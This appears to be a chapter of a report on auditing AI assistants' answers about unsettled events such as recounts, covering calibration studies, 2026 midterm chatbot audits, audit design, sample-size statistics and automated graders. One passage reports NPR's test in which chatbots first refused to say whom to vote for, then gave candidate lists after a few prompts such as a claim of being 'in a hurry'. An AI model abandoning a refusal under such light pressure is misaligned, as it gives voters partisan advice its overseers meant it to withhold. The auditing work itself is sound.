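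Adding new knowledge can also make a model's confidence out of date. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues examined copies of three open models saved at successive points in training in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (September 2026). They trained add-ons on early copies to estimate confidence, then tested them on later copies, which knew more. They paid particular attention to questions that one copy answered correctly and another got wrong, because a good estimate should change with the model's knowledge.

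The problem was largely hidden on ordinary tests, where Wang and colleagues reused an early copy's confidence for a later copy's answers and a right answer still had higher confidence than a wrong one more than 80 per cent of the time. On questions where knowledge had changed, that rate was 50 per cent, no better than chance. Add-ons trained on early copies did better than reused confidence, but worse than add-ons trained on the later copies themselves. Training an add-on on several early copies instead of one raised the rate from 64 to 81 per cent for one model on trivia questions, but made almost no difference for another.

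In those tests the model's knowledge changed while the facts stayed the same, but with an unresolved fact both can change. A model whose training data end on 25 November might be confident that Schimmel won, and a version updated in January would instead need to be confident that Fournier won, even though its data still contained the old reports. Wang and colleagues' design could test this if developers chose questions whose official answer had changed between versions, such as those about quashed convictions, revised death tolls and overturned counts.

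## How can answers be audited before the facts are settled?

An auditor who wants to know how assistants describe an ongoing recount has to question them before anyone knows the final result, whereas a developer can wait for the recount to finish before turning it into training data.

### Grading without an answer key

An auditor can record what officials had declared when the assistant answered, which steps remained and what the published evidence supported, then grade the answer against that record. Alternatively, the auditor can store the answer and score it after the question is resolved.

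An audit needs both the evidence available when the answer was given and the final result. Judging answers by the final result alone would reward lucky guesses, as it would in training. But auditors need the outcomes of many events to check whether an assistant's probabilities are calibrated.

Auditors have to save chatbots' answers on the day they are given. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that if nobody asks a chatbot a question at the time, nobody can find out later how it would have answered. Companies change models and hidden instructions without always announcing it, and Google's AI Overviews disappear when the user closes the page. Their own project, AI Watchman, puts the same questions to chatbots every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, it found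 that GPT-5 was refusing more questions about abortion, an increase that disappeared a week later. An auditor who tested GPT-5 only once could have missed the change or mistaken it for the model's normal behaviour.

### The 2026 election audits

Several groups tested assistants before the US midterms of November 2026. States United ran two rounds of tests. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), ran a much larger study and reported on it with Gardner. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni. Schaul and Duncan analysed more than 3,000 guides in the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026). Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News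 Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Auditor | Dates | Questions | Systems | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025, then January–February 2026 | Registration and election dates, then a wider set that included candidates | ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries | A false statement, checked against official state websites | 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google, then 0% for both |
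| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | News, including elections | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | An error, bias or a poor choice of sources | 90% of election answers |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek | A false, outdated or incomplete answer | 29% in English |
| IFPG | October 2026 | Voting logistics, worded like Google's autocomplete suggestions | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products | An outdated or inaccurate statement | 13.9% |
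| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | A voter guide for an address in every US county | Six chatbots | The wrong congressional district | 22% of guides that named a district |

The auditors asked different questions and counted different things as errors, so these rates don't show which audit found the worst assistants or whether assistants improved. ChatGPT made no factual errors in States United's second round. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell short on 11 per cent of de la Fuente and colleagues' English questions, and in October ChatGPT gave IFPG a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in ten. These results don't mean that ChatGPT got worse during the year.

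An audit's error rate depends heavily on whether it counts omissions. States United's error rate covered only false statements. In the same round, ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor, which a stricter audit would have counted as failures. De la Fuente and colleagues did count omissions, such as a missing deadline, and these made up more than half of their 29 per cent. Outdated and inaccurate answers came to 12 per cent.

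How serious an error is also matters. In IFPG's October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate statement, but only 5.9 per cent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Forum AI's 90 per cent is the most alarming figure but the least informative, because it combines three kinds of fault. Nearly 36 per cent of the election answers contained a factual error. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, Forum AI also found that about 15 per cent of all answers cited foreign state-controlled media. Claude cited China's Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has, a question it could answer correctly while still citing an unsuitable source.

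Auditors also have to decide how to score an assistant that doesn't answer. In Schaul and Duncan's test, 48 per cent of the guides named no congressional district, and 22 per cent of the rest named the wrong one. That makes about 11 per cent of all guides wrong (0.52 × 0.22) and about 41 per cent right. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Claude and Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

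Missing answers may also partly explain why States United found no errors in its second round. From about 2 February 2026, Google replaced many of its written summaries about elections with bare lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 answers in that round were such lists. If the other 323 all contained text, finding no errors in them is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1 per cent, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is about 3/*n* for *n* independent answers. The two rounds also covered different questions and states, so the fall from 8.2 per cent isn't a reliable measure of progress.

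States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The AI's answer mentioned making search "more monetizable", and States United treated this as an acknowledgement by Google. But a chatbot's account of its developer's motives is weak evidence of what those motives are.

### How the companies replied

The strongest objection was that the auditors may have tested a different version of the product from the one voters use. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by NPR, says IFPG did part of its research through an API, the interface software developers use. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar, but that comparison was internal. The same objection applies to de la Fuente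 and colleagues, who tested every model except Meta's through an API and warned that voters might see different answers in the apps.

NPR ran a smaller test itself, posing as three New York voters with different politics and asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most people use ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to treat the result as an error rate, but the test still found a weakness that an audit with only one prompt per conversation would have missed.

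Microsoft said it was looking into the Post's results, and Google said that AI Mode checks its claims against trusted data. Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. Schaul and Duncan noticed that ChatGPT's responses also seemed to change after they contacted OpenAI, so anyone who repeated their test would have been testing a different product. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* describes AI companies as constantly tinkering with their models. On 20 October, months after the June audit, OpenAI announced that official voting information from Democracy Works was now available in ChatGPT in the United States.

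### Mostly settled facts

Almost all the questions in these audits had official answers when they were asked. Registration deadlines and district boundaries vary from place to place, but they had already been set. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how the same assistants would describe a recount.

A few questions came closer to testing unsettled facts. In early 2026, candidates in Arizona were still filing to run for governor, so even a complete list of candidates could change. IFPG asked who was winning particular races, and all the platforms commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states whose rules had recently changed. In Pennsylvania, a federal appeals court had ruled in 2025 that officials couldn't reject a mail ballot solely because the voter had left out the date or written the wrong one. Each of the six models gave the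 old rule in English, Spanish or both. An assistant could miss an updated vote count just as easily.

IFPG planned to ask another set of questions after the election, about winners, legal disputes and final results. It doesn't appear to have published those findings, which would be the most relevant.

### Why Claude searched often and still made errors

In the IFPG study, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of voting questions, the worst rate the nonprofit reported. De la Fuente and colleagues rated only 64 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's English answers accurate and complete. Yet in Anthropic's test that spring, Sonnet 4.6 had searched the web for 95 per cent of election prompts and Opus 4.7 for 92 per cent.

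Together, the figures suggest that most of Claude's wrong answers came after it had searched. If Claude searched for 92 of every 100 questions in the IFPG study and got the other eight all wrong, about 25 of its 33 wrong answers would still have come after a search. Those errors would have come from poor queries, bad pages or misreading.

Unreliable web pages are a plausible cause of errors. Schaul and Duncan traced one ChatGPT error about a county in Georgia to a website whose owner called himself "just a guy with a laptop" and whose content was largely AI-generated.

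The calculation assumes that Claude searched as often for IFPG as for Anthropic, which may be false. Autocomplete suggestions are often short and undated, and some safeguards may have been missing from the API. A difference in searching would matter because De la Fuente and colleagues found that, across six models, only a third of answers that cited no sources were complete, and fewer than one in ten in Spanish. Those answers probably lacked sources because the model hadn't searched. To find out which explanation is right, an auditor would have to record, for each graded answer, whether Claude searched and which pages it read.

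### A full audit, step by step

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) is the best published precedent for such an audit. It tested 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, combining 573 questions with 22 variations in wording and context to make 12,606 prompts. Some of the questions were about the election's outcome and were put to the models before anyone knew it.

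Many models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred forecasts from the models' answers about exit polls. Suppose a model expects 64 per cent of all voters to call the economy bad, including 40 per cent of Harris's voters and 80 per cent of Trump's. If *h* is Harris's share of their combined vote:

40*h* + 80(1 − *h*) = 64, which gives *h* = 0.4

The models implied a Trump victory in their answers to some exit-poll questions and a Harris victory in their answers to others, so they had no consistent forecast. These models are now old, but auditors can still use the method to check whether an assistant's probabilities are consistent with each other.

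An audit of the next close elections could go like this:

1. Choose the questions by a rule, before they resolve. One rule would be to include every state legislative race with a margin under half a percentage point on the morning after the vote, plus a random sample of races with wider margins. The easy races would expose an assistant that hedges everything.
2. Add control questions whose answers shouldn't change, such as how a recount works. Cen and colleagues did this too. If the answers to these questions shift overnight, the company has probably changed the model or its instructions.
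3. At fixed times, save the official notices, vote totals and main news reports, and write that day's answer key from them. Two people should write it separately and settle any differences before they see the assistants' answers.
4. Put each question to each assistant several times, in new conversations and in the app that the public uses. Use several wordings, including one with no date and one with a premise that has become false, such as "By how many votes did Schimmel win?" Add follow-up questions to some conversations.
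5. Save every answer in full, with its links, the time, the product and model version, and any sign that the assistant searched.
6. Grade the answers against that day's key for official status, confidence, attribution and date.
7. After the result, score the stored probabilities and keep asking until the answers change.

De la Fuente and colleagues followed part of this plan. Before grading anything, they compiled full answers from official sources that were current at the time of testing. But they gave each model each prompt only once, so they couldn't tell a consistent error from a chance one.

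Here is how a grader might mark four answers to "Who won Ohio's 44th House District?", all given on 2 December.

| Answer | Official status | Confidence | Attribution | Date | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Schimmel won by 40 votes." | Wrong, because it omits the corrected totals and the recount | Far too high | None | None | False |
| "Fournier won." | Wrong, because it omits the certificate and the recount | A little too high | None | None | True |
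| "The result is disputed." | Incomplete | Too vague to mark | None | None | Nothing to score |
| "Lucas County certified Schimmel on 23 November, but its corrected totals of 1 December put Fournier 312 votes ahead. Fournier will probably win the recount." | Right | Reasonable | The county | Both dates | True |

The final result can't separate "Fournier won" from the much better last answer. The marks for status, attribution and date can.

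The auditor could easily have measured how quickly answers changed in Ohio. Starting with the board's vote on 4 December, the auditor could have asked each assistant every hour who won, and recorded when it first named Fournier as the certified winner and when it began doing so in nearly every attempt. The later time matters because an assistant can give the new answer and then the old one an hour later. The auditor should also repeat the question weeks later, in case a search brings up an old page.

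### How many claims are enough?

Suppose an audit collects 200 claims that an assistant called 80 per cent likely, and 150 prove true. That is 75 per cent, so the assistant was overconfident by 5 percentage points in this sample. If it were perfectly calibrated, and the claims were independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

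The gap is about 1.8 standard errors. A perfectly calibrated assistant would do at least this badly by chance about one time in 20, and would be off by 5 points or more in either direction nearly one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence of overconfidence. An auditor would need about 530 independent claims to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

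Claims about the same event aren't independent. "Schimmel will take the seat", "The recount won't change the winner" and "Republicans will hold District 44" all turned out to be false together. Suppose the 200 claims come from 20 races, ten per race, with a correlation of 0.3 between claims about the same race. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, and the standard error rises to about 5.4 points. The 200 claims provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the 5-point gap is smaller than the deviation typically expected by chance.

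Asking an assistant about one race 50 times shows how consistent its answers are, but not whether its confidence is justified, because the race has only one outcome. Few elections go to a recount in any year, so an auditor would have to combine several years of recounts or add other questions that resolve often, such as whether the next revision will lower a jobs figure. If the auditor mixes subjects, overconfidence about trials could cancel out underconfidence about recounts in the average.

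Auditors need far fewer than 530 races to check whether an assistant reports official status correctly. If it calls an uncertified candidate "certified" in 18 of 20 attempts, those 20 attempts are enough to show the fault.

### Bias in the choice of questions

An auditor who chose races in December would probably pick Ohio's District 44, because its result changed. A sample of such races would make an assistant that trusts certified counts look unreliable, even though those counts are nearly always right. Choosing races in advance by a rule prevents this.

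The 2026 audits had other biases, some of them deliberate. De la Fuente and colleagues picked ten states partly for their recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies, and warned that the results don't represent the whole country. Schaul and Duncan used addresses in every county, which can give a county of a few hundred people as much weight as Los Angeles County. IFPG tested how chatbots respond to attacks on candidates but used only attacks on Democrats, so its results can't show whether the chatbots handle attacks on Republicans the same way.

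### Who could run the audits?

AI companies could run the most complete audits because they have the logs, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. When NPR asked about voting advice, Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. Only Anthropic could have produced that figure, and outsiders can't check it.

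Metaxa and Engler draw on two decades of social media research to argue that outsiders can't rely on companies for data. They want researchers to build permanent monitoring systems instead, although they admit this is costly across many topics, countries and languages. Universities, charities and newsrooms could all run such systems, but they have interests of their own. The Post, for example, disclosed partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon, which makes Alexa+. Election officials know the rules best but might hesitate to fail an assistant for repeating an official mistake.

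Outsiders can do a good deal without permission, since anyone can open accounts, ask questions and save the replies. For the rest they need companies to provide:

- a notice whenever the model, its instructions or its search system changes
- a log for each test answer, showing whether the assistant searched, what queries it sent and which pages it read
- test access that behaves like the public app
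- a sample of real questions about open events, without personal details

Auditors would learn more about what people ask during a count from the real questions than from autocomplete suggestions. They should also keep some test accounts secret, so that a company can't give those accounts special treatment.

Answers given to personal accounts are harder to audit because assistants increasingly remember their users. States United tried to measure this with a Google account that had a history of visiting election-sceptic websites. All 79 answers the account received came after Google had switched to lists of links, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the account from the effect of the new format.

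### Can a model do the grading?

An audit that repeats hundreds of questions every day produces too many answers for people to read, so a language model has to mark most of them. Models can make basic mistakes when marking. On CORDA, a website of civic AI tests, an automatic judge gave a score of zero to GPT-4o's response to a request GPT-4o was supposed to refuse. GPT-4o had replied, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", but the judge had recorded this refusal as an answer.

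Even a fairly accurate grader can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose 6 per cent of answers are wrong, and the grader catches 90 per cent of them but also fails 5 per cent of the good ones. It will report an error rate of:

0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10, or 10 per cent

Nearly half the answers it marks as wrong will be fine. If people check a large enough random sample of the grades, the auditor can estimate both kinds of mistake and correct the total. De la Fuente and colleagues used a model to grade 600 answers to leading questions about disputed election claims. Analysts checked 5 per cent of the grades, or about 30, and put the model's accuracy at between 92 and 100 per cent. By the rule of thumb above, even 30 correct grades out of 30 would be consistent with an error rate of up to 10 per cent.

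Graders also need to recognise when an uncertain answer is right. The models refuted the claims in 91 per cent of those English answers, which de la Fuente and colleagues say agrees with other research, citing a Brennan Center report on AI and election disinformation. But five of the six models did not refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The state ordered a new congressional election in 2019 because a political operative had illegally collected absentee ballots. Depending on the exact claim, the most accurate answer may have been one that neither accepted nor rejected it.

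Hindsight can leak into grading, as it can into training, and lead the grading model to mark down an answer that was careful when it was written on 24 November. The auditor should turn off the model's search, give it only the evidence saved on the date of the question, and test it by including some answers with known faults.

A grader may also share the assistants' mistakes. All six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave Pennsylvania's old rule on undated ballots in at least one language. If one of them had graded the others from memory, it could easily have accepted the same error. The researchers caught it because they had looked up the court ruling first.
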